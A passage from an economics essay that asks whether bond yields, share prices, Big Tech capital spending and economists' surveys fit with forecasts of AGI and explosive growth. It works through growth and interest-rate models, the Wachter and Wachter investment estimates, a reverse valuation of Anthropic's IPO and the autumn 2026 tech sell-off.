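They then added up only the changes from the day before each AI release to the day after. They took the 26 release dates from Andrews and Farboodi's list but moved Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seven weeks earlier to correct an error. In these three-day windows, the estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points. The fall was significant at the 5% level in one model and at the 10% level in two others.

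Other kinds of news explained little of the rise either. On average across the four models, the natural rate rose by 116 basis points. It rose by 23 basis points around 52 dates with government budget news and fell by 23 around Federal Reserve meetings. On days without any of these events, it rose by more than 116 basis points in total, which Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle.

The short windows address one criticism of Andrews and Farboodi, that unrelated news can easily affect yields over six or twelve weeks. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also found a quick reaction. Around 17 releases, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points in three days and 9.0 in fifteen. They argue that the fall could reflect optimism about growth, because a faster-growing economy would strengthen the government's finances.

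But short windows can miss the reaction to news that investors need time to understand. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value a week later. Björkegren cites this fall as an example of a delayed reaction.

Real yields fell much more than the estimates of the natural rate. Christensen and Rudebusch's daily averages imply that the ten-year TIPS yield fell about 97 basis points in total across the AI windows. Most of this must have come from lower compensation for risk or lower rates expected over the next few years, so the decline can't all be attributed to changed beliefs about long-run growth. The asset manager PIMCO suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may increase demand for safe assets and lower the natural rate for some years, even if it eventually raises growth.

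These results are evidence against the idea that major closed releases pushed real rates up, but AI could still have raised them in other ways. The AI windows cover only 75 of the 1,431 trading days in the sample. Investors also learn about AI from company earnings, spending plans and seeing the technology in use, which need not coincide with a new model. The list also leaves out open-weight models, which may have raised yields.

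None of these bond studies covers 2026, when the ordinary ten-year yield rose by about one percentage point. It is still unclear whether AI releases contributed to that rise.

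## What do stock prices and AI investment imply?

AI has moved share prices and company budgets far more visibly than bond yields. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment that year. Investors and managers expect large profits from AI, but that is weak evidence of explosive economic growth. A company can earn enormous profits in an economy that grows 2% a year, and faster growth can lower share prices.

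### Why faster growth need not raise share prices

In the simplest model, a share's price is the present value of all its future dividends. If dividends grow at a constant rate g and investors require a return of r, the price is 1/(r − g) times the yearly dividend. A share that pays $1 a year is worth $50 if dividends grow 2% a year and investors require a 4% return.

Faster dividend growth would raise the price if nothing else changed. But savers also demand a higher return when the whole economy grows faster. Leaving out risk and extinction, r = ρ + θg, where ρ is impatience and θ is the preference for smoothing consumption. Substituting this into the price formula gives:

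price ÷ dividend = 1 / (ρ + (θ − 1)g)

Suppose ρ is 2%. If θ is 1, growth drops out of the formula, and the ratio is 50 whether the economy grows 2% or 30% a year. If θ is 2, the ratio falls from 25 to 11 as growth rises from 2% to 7%. If θ is 0.5, close to Chow and colleagues' cross-country estimate, the ratio doubles from 100 to 200 as growth rises from 2% to 3%. Halperin likewise said in the Mercatus Center interview that higher growth might or might not push stocks up.

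AI companies differ from the market as a whole because their share of the economy can grow. Suppose they pay 3% of all dividends today and will pay 8% from 2036. With ρ at 2% and θ at 1, their stock would be worth about 2.4 times as much as if the figure stayed at 3%, even if the economy grew no faster. Other companies' stock would lose as much value in total as AI companies' stock gained. If AI companies instead took the extra income from workers, the whole market could rise without any change in growth.

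### From capital spending to productivity

A company that builds a data center must expect customers to pay for using it. Wachter and Wachter (2026) used this idea in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* to estimate how much productivity would have to rise to justify AI investment. They looked at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. None of these companies had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts and other filings.

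| Year | Capital spending by the five companies | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The comparison with AI spending is rough because some of that spending is outside the United States.

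Wachter and Wachter's spending forecasts have held up so far. They assumed that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would spend $690 billion in 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, a tally of technology companies' spending, Fitzgerald (2026) found that the four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, close to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $985 billion.

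Wachter and Wachter first estimate how much AI capital the companies already had. They assume that a quarter of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, so they treat the $155 billion spent in 2022 as just enough to replace that quarter. On these assumptions, the companies owned about $620 billion of AI capital.

In the model, companies keep investing until the last dollar spent only just earns its required return. If AI productivity rises by a factor of x, they want x times as much capital. Getting there in the first year costs 620 × (x − 0.75), in billions of dollars, because three quarters of the old equipment is still usable. Replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years costs another 620 × 0.75x. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, so:

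620 × (1.75x − 0.75) = 2,452

The solution is x ≈ 2.7. The companies break even on their last dollar of investment only if AI productivity rises 2.7-fold.

This rise applies only to the AI sector, which in the model produced 3.1% of output before the boom. Adding 1.7 times that amount makes the economy about 5% larger by 2030, or roughly 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, compared this to the IT boom of the 1990s in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026). The extra growth is more than twice the 0.3 points a year that the Dallas Federal Reserve and Goldman Sachs expect from AI, but far from a new Industrial Revolution.

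### Two coin flips

Wachter and Wachter also consider what happens if more booms follow. They assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold rise in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the 5% figure comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they support that choice by citing the wide spread of AGI forecasts on Metaculus and in Grace and colleagues' survey. The 20% and 58% figures therefore aren't independent evidence that those forecasts are right.

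Spending in 2028 will offer a partial check. In the model, companies would spend about $1.7 trillion that year if they saw a 50% chance of another boom the next year and could build instantly.

Wachter and Wachter call the two-boom outcome the "singularity". It adds about 8 percentage points a year to growth from 2024 to 2030. Total growth would then be around 11% a year, roughly a third of the rate that counts as explosive growth.

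Some AI company leaders expect much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. Reaching that level would take three further booms. Elon Musk has predicted that the economy will double in five or six years, which also exceeds Wachter and Wachter's highest scenario. The five companies' investment is therefore evidence that the commercial opportunity is large, but not that their leaders or rivals are right about the most dramatic outcomes.

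### Where the 7% growth rate comes from

For the period after 2030, Wachter and Wachter rely on share prices. In May 2026, the dividend yield on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, its yearly dividends divided by its price, was 1.06%. They assume an equity premium of 5%, meaning that investors expect stocks to return 5 percentage points more a year than safe bonds. Adding the thirty-year real bond yield of 2.7% gives an expected stock return of 7.7%, which they round to 8%. By the price formula, dividends must then grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold boom produces average growth of 6.8%, so they use that probability for every year after 2030.

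The result depends heavily on the assumed premium. If investors required a return only 3 percentage points above the bond yield, the same prices would imply dividend growth of about 4.6%. Share buybacks also affect the result, because companies use them to return cash to shareholders without paying dividends. If buybacks were as large as dividends, the total payout would be 2.1% of the market's value, and a 5% premium would imply total payout growth of 5.6%.

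Two of the paper's assumptions are also in tension. When Wachter and Wachter infer growth from share prices, they hold the required return fixed, as if global investors would supply any amount of money at that rate. Later, when calculating interest rates, they set θ at 1. The price of a claim on the whole economy's consumption is then 49.5 times yearly consumption at any growth rate, so share prices in that version of the model contain no information about growth.

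The 7% is also the growth rate of the AI sector. The whole economy would approach that rate only once AI produced nearly all output. If no further boom arrives by 2030, the model's average forecast is that AI will have made the economy 30% larger by 2050, which is about one percentage point of extra growth a year.

### Why the safe interest rate barely rises

Under the simple formula with θ = 1, the safe interest rate would rise by four percentage points if growth were certain to be four points higher. Wachter and Wachter find a much smaller effect because growth in their model comes in rare jumps. They also use separate numbers for people's wish to smooth consumption over time (θ = 1) and people's dislike of risk (3 in their main example).

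In the extreme case where AI already makes up the whole economy, each year brings a 4% chance of a boom that nearly doubles consumption. This adds an average of 3.7 percentage points to growth. But the chance of ten years without a boom is about two thirds, so savers cannot count on being rich and still value a safe bond. The safe interest rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

Stocks do best in a boom, when everyone is richer and an extra dollar matters less. Investors therefore demand a higher average return to hold them, so the equity premium rises by about three points, from 0.4% to 3.5%. The increases in the safe rate and the premium add up to the 3.7 points of extra growth.

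The three-point rise applies only to this extreme case. With AI at its projected share of output in 2030, the premium rises by 0.6 points at most. In the extreme case, the safe rate rises by about two points if risk aversion is 1, but by less than 0.1 points if it is 6. Faster growth would also make US government debt safer, which Wachter and Wachter estimate could offset another 0.2–0.4 points of the rise in Treasury yields.

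A half-point rise would be hard to detect, since long-term real yields have often moved by more than that for other reasons. Bond investors could therefore agree with Wachter and Wachter about AI without pushing yields far above 3%. But if investors were confident of a boom within ten years, they would not value bonds this highly, because their result relies on most decades passing without one.

### Do companies judge their own prospects correctly?

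The calculation assumes that companies invest rationally. When a listener to The Capitol Forum's call pointed this out, Jessica Wachter agreed that it was an assumption made in advance. She defended it by saying that the largest companies have mostly invested well over the past 20 years. The interviewer disagreed, citing Meta's spending on the metaverse.

Managers may be too optimistic about AI, in which case the 2.7-fold rise is an upper bound on the true gain, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge in their slides. Telecommunications companies made this kind of mistake in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed at the time. The cables later proved useful, so investors can lose money even on a technology that transforms part of the economy.

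Companies may also overbuild because each hopes to beat the others. If five companies each build enough data centers to serve the same customers, each could be acting sensibly given its own hopes, but they cannot all win those customers. Wachter and Wachter address this by repeating the calculation for each company separately. The required rise in productivity is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

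This does not fully answer the objection, because each company may still be counting customers it hopes to take from the other four. If realistic market shares would justify only half of the $2,452 billion, the same formula gives a 1.6-fold rise in productivity, which would make the economy less than 2% larger.

The required rise also depends on how long the equipment is assumed to last. It falls to about 2.2-fold if only 15% of AI capital wears out each year, because the companies would then have started with more of it.

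Other errors would make the estimate too low. The model assumes that companies catch up with the boom in 2024, but most of the spending comes later. Correcting for this raises the figure to between 3.4 and 5.0. Wachter and Wachter also leave out xAI and several smaller data center companies, and they assume that competition removes any profit above the required return. If companies expect to earn more than that, they must expect a larger rise in productivity. The model excludes any gains from AI in the rest of the economy.

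Companies' plans suggest that they can justify their spending without transformative AI. Amazon told investors in October that its cloud division, AWS, could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon or Google that quarter.

The companies are also running short of spare cash. In the year to September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier. As they rely more on outside money, their investment will depend more on what lenders believe about AI.

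### What Anthropic's share price requires

A reverse valuation is an estimate of the profits that would justify a company's market value. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. On 24 November the shares closed at $81.90, so the company was worth about $1.48 trillion.

Suppose Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares for ten years. Suppose also that in 2036 it is a mature company worth 20 times its yearly profit, and that it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit. The table shows what it would need to earn, in today's dollars, to give shareholders different yearly returns above inflation.

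| Yearly return | Company value in 2036 | Profit in 2036 | Revenue in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $3.2 trillion | $160 billion | $530 billion |
| 10% | $3.8 trillion | $190 billion | $640 billion |
| 15% | $6.0 trillion | $300 billion | $1,000 billion |

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026. A company starting from that level would have to grow by 27–35% a year for a decade to reach the revenues in the table. Few companies have grown that fast for so long from such a large base.

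Even so, the economy would not need to grow faster than usual. US GDP is about $31.5 trillion, and at 2% growth it would be about $38 trillion in 2036. Revenue of $1 trillion would be 2.6% of that, and some of that revenue would come from other countries. Amazon hopes to earn about as much from AWS. An AI that did a modest share of the world's office work could bring in that much without causing a new Industrial Revolution.

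The price is also consistent with some chance of transformative AI. An investor might see a 10% chance that Anthropic builds it and is worth $10 trillion in today's money, and a 90% chance that the company is worth about $530 billion. The weighted average is also $1.48 trillion. An investor who expects steady commercial success could therefore pay the same price as one who is betting on a small chance of transformative AI.

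### When faster AI makes shares fall

In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, companies replace white-collar workers with AI, and those workers then spend less. Companies respond to the weak demand by cutting costs with more AI. Output keeps growing but almost none of the income goes to workers, a situation the essay calls "ghost GDP". The essay spread widely, and share prices fell at about the same time.

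Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead stock investors look. He also doubted the essay's economics, because somebody has to receive the income from everything the economy produces and then spend or invest it. His interviewer said that the economist Alex Imas had tried to reproduce the story in formal models and found that it required extreme assumptions.

If the essay caused the fall, investors sold because they imagined AI succeeding quickly and hurting most companies' customers. The essay described a scenario rather than reporting a technical advance, so a large reaction would suggest that investors had not fully considered this possibility. That would count against the view that prices already reflect all public information about AI. But the only evidence that the essay caused the fall is the timing, and other news could have caused it.

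The prospect of slower AI can lower share prices too. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 147 points, or less than 1%, on a Monday in September after AI executives called for slower development. Together with the Citrini episode, this suggests that a drop in share prices does not show whether investors' timelines have become longer or shorter.

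### The autumn 2026 sell-off

The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October and then fell sharply. Some of the losses came from competition. Alphabet's shares dropped 13% on 29 October, their worst day ever, after the company reported slower growth in search advertising. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) explained that this was partly because people were using Google's own AI mode. Better AI can therefore reduce the profits of a company that builds it.

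Financing and politics mattered more the following week. On 5 November investors worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay data centers, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Analysts at UBS thought that about 30% of the US capacity planned for 2028 could be at risk. Nvidia fell 9%, and CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing power, fell 12%. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. Amazon and Alphabet, which have large businesses outside AI, fell 2.5% and 2%.

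Fear of delays and expensive borrowing explains this pattern better than a general loss of faith in AI. Ted Parkhill, an investment manager, told Reuters that AI would certainly transform the world in the long run, but that not every AI share was priced correctly. The news was still somewhat relevant to timelines, because a data center shortage could slow AI development as well as reduce profits.

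By 25 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, had briefly fallen 20% below its record. Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) attributed the day's losses to doubts about returns on AI spending and to new tariff proposals. Investors also expected higher interest rates, which can lower share prices even if expectations about AI don't change. Anthropic's shares had closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and lost 16% over the next three. Beliefs about when AGI will arrive are unlikely to have changed that much in less than a week.

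During the sell-off, Metaculus forecasters and the AI Futures Project both shortened their AI timelines. Stock investors may have disagreed, or they may have expected faster AI progress but smaller profits for the companies that build it.

News about revenue is more informative, because it shows what customers will pay for AI. On 4 December, AI shares fell again after reports that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The company's latest model had received a muted response. Weak revenue would be a reason to expect slower growth from AI if customers found new models less useful than expected, but if they switched to a rival, it would mainly change who earns the profits.

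The ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02% the same day. The simple theory predicts such a fall when investors expect less growth from AI. But the government also reported that the economy had unexpectedly lost jobs in November, and investors often buy Treasury bonds when shares fall, so the move cannot be attributed to changed beliefs about AI.

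## Does AI that matches humans mean explosive growth?

A company can profit enormously from AI while the economy grows at its usual pace, and AGI might arrive without speeding up growth much. In that case, forecasters and bond investors could both be right, because forecasters are predicting when AGI will arrive and bond investors are predicting growth. The more likely AGI is to bring explosive growth, the less of the gap this explains.

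### From passing tests to human extinction

People use the terms "AGI" and "transformative AI" for events that range from an AI doing well on exams to the end of humanity. The table begins with the event that would change the world least.

| Event | Whose forecasts or prices address it | What 30% growth would still require |
|---|---|---|
| A system passes a set of tests | Metaculus forecasters, Manifold traders | Longer projects, most physical work, wide use |
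| AI can do most remote work | LEAP's experts, the AI Futures Project | Most physical work, wide use |
| Machines can do all work better and more cheaply | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Wide use, and enough machines |
| The economy grows 30% a year | Bond investors | Nothing |
| Humanity dies out | Bond investors, participants in the 2022 tournament | Does not apply |

Kalshi's main AGI contracts do not fit in the table, because they pay out on a company's announcement, whatever its system can do.

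The value of a bond's payments to its owner depends on outcomes such as growth and extinction, not on whether AI can pass tests, do remote work or replace all labour. AI could kill everyone before the economy sped up at all, so extinction does not depend on growth.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* provides the most direct evidence on how AI's abilities might turn into growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 essay on AI and interest rates, was also on the team. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

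Respondents judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle nearly all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives. Robots can do the dishes in any home in the world, faster than most people.

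In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use it.

The table gives each group's average probabilities and its median forecasts of yearly US growth in 2045–2049.

| Group | Moderate or rapid progress | Rapid progress | Growth, all things considered | Growth if progress is rapid |
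|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 62% | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists also expected 2.5% growth in 2025–2029, while most government and private forecasters expect about 2%. Economists could expect both such capable AI and such ordinary growth because they didn't expect growth to be much faster even in the rapid scenario. For those years, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probability of each scenario gives 2.5%. If economists had expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the same calculation would have given 6.2%.

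Growth of 3.5% would still matter. Karger and colleagues calculate that the rapid scenario would produce an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter larger than the $43.7 trillion implied by economists' overall forecasts. The median economist was very unsure about growth in this scenario, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. A quarter of the AI industry and policy staff gave a central forecast of 10% or more, but no group's median was close to 30%.

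The survey's sample is a weakness, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it. The final group of economists included just two from the list of prominent names, such as Nobel laureates. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn respondents towards ordinary growth forecasts.

The responses may also be out of date, although a newer survey suggests that this matters less for growth forecasts than for timelines. LEAP's experts answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026. Their median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. But LEAP's economists expected no more growth in 2025–2029 under that scenario than the main survey's economists did (3.0% compared with 3.3%), and the median overall growth forecast was 2.5% in both surveys.

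### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Published growth forecasts vary far more than the survey's medians. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, to about 30 points, from the research group Epoch AI's GATE model.

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy. He assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Automating a task reduces its labour cost by 27% on average. After allowing for costs other than labour, he calculates that the economy would become 0.71% more productive over the decade.

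Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead assume that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years. In their model, growth rises to about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%.

Acemoglu and Korinek describe very different AI systems. The economist Cunningham therefore concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its account of the dispute with the question of which jobs AI can automate.

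Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring where the spread in economists' forecasts came from. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one and combined all the economists' forecasts into a single distribution of possible growth rates. They then split the variance, a standard measure of spread, into four parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

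Here Y is growth, R is the scenario, I is an economist picked at random, and E is an average. The rows of the table are in the same order as the terms in the formula.

| Source of the spread | Growth in 2025–2029 | Growth in 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
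| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists disagree with each other mainly about how a given level of AI would affect growth. That disagreement accounts for 16.1% of the variance in the nearer forecasts, while disagreement about how fast AI will advance accounts for 0.3%.

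Merging the slow and moderate scenarios exaggerates this contrast. Suppose two economists agree on how much growth each scenario would bring, but one thinks slow progress is more likely and the other moderate progress. They will forecast different growth for the merged scenario, and the method will count this as a disagreement about economics. About two thirds of the 16.1% comes from the merged scenario. The rest, 5.6% of the variance, comes from the rapid scenario and is still far more than 0.3%.

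The small effect that economists expect from AI also limits how much the pace of AI progress can change their growth forecasts. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median economist thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant 30% growth, the same increase in probability would raise expected growth by almost four points.

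Cunningham could therefore be right about people who think that sufficiently advanced AI would transform the economy, since they mostly disagree about the pace. The economists in the survey doubt that it would transform the economy at all. Even so, some of the gap between their 3.5% and Korinek and Suh's 18% may exist because they imagine the technology differently. In written answers, respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. If software became very capable but robots remained clumsy, the economy would still need people for a lot of work.

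### Why growth might stay ordinary

Adoption takes time, which could delay a boom even after AI matches humans. In a summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the researchers report that economists often cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which spread for decades before productivity rose much. In the paper's rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. If the delay were long, today's bonds would also mature before the boom. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, according to a study that Cunningham summarises. If AGI arrived in 2030 and took as long, a thirty-year bond bought now would mature before productivity rose.

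AI may spread faster than electricity did, because companies can rent it over the internet without rebuilding their factories. A system that can do a manager's job could also help a company reorganise. Slow adoption is therefore a better argument against a boom in the 2030s than in the 2050s.

Bottlenecks could limit growth even after everyone has adopted AI. Suppose that every product requires a fixed mix of tasks, and that AI does some of them for free while people do the rest. Workers whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining ones. If AI does 60% of the work, the remaining 40% eventually has 2.5 times as many workers as before, so the economy can produce at most 2.5 times as much, however capable the AI becomes.

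| Share of work AI does | Largest possible increase in output | Extra growth per year if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times | 4.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |

Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, whose 2023 forecast is on Cunningham's list, estimate that cognitive work makes up about 60% of the economy's value. If so, AI that did all office work and no physical work would roughly double or triple ordinary growth rates for a couple of decades before growth slowed again. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical tasks, so its experts could be right about AGI even if no explosive growth follows.

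The fixed mix of tasks is a pessimistic assumption, because output could rise further if people bought more of whatever AI made cheap. But the opposite shift is also familiar. When one part of the economy becomes very productive, its prices fall, and people spend a growing share of their money on things that are still expensive, such as care. Rapid progress in that part then adds less and less to total growth.

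Some economists in the survey thought physical limits would cap growth however quickly AI improved, because power plants, chip factories and data centers take years to build. Others pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth of 10% or more a year. That is a reason for caution, though sustained growth of 2% was also unprecedented in 1700.

Governments may also slow AI down. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that regulation could reduce Europe's productivity gains by over 30%, assuming it halved AI use in the work it covered. Preventing explosive growth everywhere would be much harder than reducing a modest gain, because countries that banned the technology would soon fall far behind and be under great pressure to lift the ban.

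### How growth could become explosive

Clancy and Besiroglu write in *The Great Inflection?* that many people who work on AI expect the world to change dramatically once machines can do most cognitive work. The economic argument for explosive growth is strongest if machines can do physical work too, because they can then build more of themselves.

In an ordinary economy, extra machines become less useful as they accumulate, because there are not enough people to run them. If machines can replace people completely, this limit disappears, and doubling the number of machines doubles output. Growth is then:

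growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Replacing all labour with machines isn't enough by itself to cause explosive growth. The machines must also pay for themselves quickly, or people must save far more than they do now. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, roughly as much as capital does in rich countries today. If the economy reinvests 20% of its output and 5% of machines wear out each year, it grows by only 1.6% a year. If a dollar's worth of machines instead produces a dollar of output a year, and the economy reinvests 40% while 10% of machines wear out, it grows by 30%.

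AI that matches humans could cause explosive growth by automating research. The number of human researchers grows slowly, and many fields need more effort for each new discovery. AI researchers could multiply as fast as companies can build computers. Their discoveries would make machines cheaper and more productive, and the larger economy could then afford more AI researchers. Philip Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this process. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the review, the growth rate itself can keep rising if AI automates both production and research.

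Research also has bottlenecks. A drug trial still takes time, and a new material may need a factory before anyone knows whether it works. Explosive growth depends on whether AI can find ways around such limits faster than they slow it down.

Epoch AI's GATE model combines automation, investment in computing and research. With its standard settings, it predicts 30% world growth by 2035. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding obstacles such as labour frictions and investor uncertainty slowed growth less than the modellers had expected. They find it hard to justify high confidence either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain.

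The model also implies that the best level of AI investment in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, more than 50 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent on all their buildings and equipment that year. Part of the gap arises because the model's figure is based on the benefit to society as a whole, while companies consider only what they can earn. But the size of the gap also suggests that the model leaves out important obstacles. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said that he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

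Even Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who take the idea of explosive growth very seriously, have separately put the chance of it happening by 2100 at about 50%, assuming that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

### From a chance of AGI to a bond yield

Suppose an investor sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, close to the Metaculus forecast, and a 10% chance that AGI would bring explosive growth well before a thirty-year bond matures. The chance of both is 5%. Using the approximation from the earlier bond example, that 5% chance adds about 0.17 percentage points to the bond's yield, too little to detect among the other forces that move interest rates.

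The assumed 10% is higher than most economists would accept. In the survey's combined forecasts, economists gave a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% in 2045–2049, even if AI progresses rapidly. The next table shows how the result changes for people with other beliefs.

| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 10% chance that it brings explosive growth | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 points | 0.96 points | 2.0 points |
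| 90% | 0.31 points | 2.0 points | 5.5 points |

Shorter AI timelines need not move the bond market, because investors can become nearly certain of AGI and still doubt that it would cause a boom. Yields would change much only if investors were confident both that AGI is coming and that it would cause a boom.

The calculation leaves out growth that is fast but not explosive. On another Metaculus question, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, with an interquartile range of 3.4% to 11.6%. That is more than twice the recent average of about 3%, and fast enough to double the economy in under ten years. Only 35 people had answered, so the figure is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe. A similar group expected 6.5% of people still to be living in extreme poverty at that point, which suggests they did not expect AGI to bring unlimited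 plenty.

Growth of this kind could affect bonds more than a small chance of explosive growth would. Suppose there is a 50% chance that growth rises by 4.4 percentage points five years from now and stays there. With the benchmark values used earlier, the thirty-year yield would be about 1.35 points higher than without AI. If the faster growth lasted only ten years, the yield would be about 0.65 points higher.

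An investor who agreed with those forecasters could accept a real yield of 3%, but only if the rate without AI were between 1.6% and 2.3%. This is plausible, since thirty-year real yields averaged 1.8% in both 2010 and 2023. The economists' forecasts are even easier to reconcile with market yields, because a 14% chance of one extra percentage point of growth over the same 25 years would add only 0.1 points to the yield.

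### People who expect both

Different definitions can therefore explain much of the apparent conflict. Most economists, the typical Metaculus forecaster and even the typical AI worker in the March 2026 survey could hold their views about AI and still find today's bond yields reasonable.

Differences in how people define AGI can't reconcile market prices with the view that AGI will arrive soon and then transform the economy or end it within a few years. Halperin's friends in San Francisco and some AI company leaders hold roughly this view. Someone who puts a 90% chance on AGI arriving soon, and a 90% chance on it then having these effects, should expect a thirty-year real yield more than five percentage points above the rate without AI. The actual yield is about 3%, so investors could share that view only if the rate without AI were below −2%.

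The conflict is even sharper for ten-year bonds. Defining AGI differently wouldn't resolve it, because these people's forecast is already about growth.

The argument about growth also doesn't affect fear of extinction, because a person can expect AI to kill everyone without believing in automated factories or fast adoption. How much this fear would raise the yield depends on the size of the risk. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and even if all of that risk fell within the next thirty years, it would add only 0.1 points to the yield. A 50% risk over the same period would add 2.3 points, so people who think the risk is that high disagree with bond investors, unless investors share the fear and something else is holding rates down.

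## Can interest rates stay low while investors expect transformative AI?

The simple theory of interest rates treats the whole population as one person, who gets richer whenever the economy booms. But AI could make the economy boom while most people's incomes stagnate. Bond yields would then depend on who buys the bonds and what those buyers expect to happen to their own incomes.

In the formula r = ρ + θg, g would be the growth of bondholders' consumption. With the benchmark values used earlier (1% for ρ and 1 for θ), bondholders who expect their consumption to grow 2% a year would accept a real yield of 3%, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

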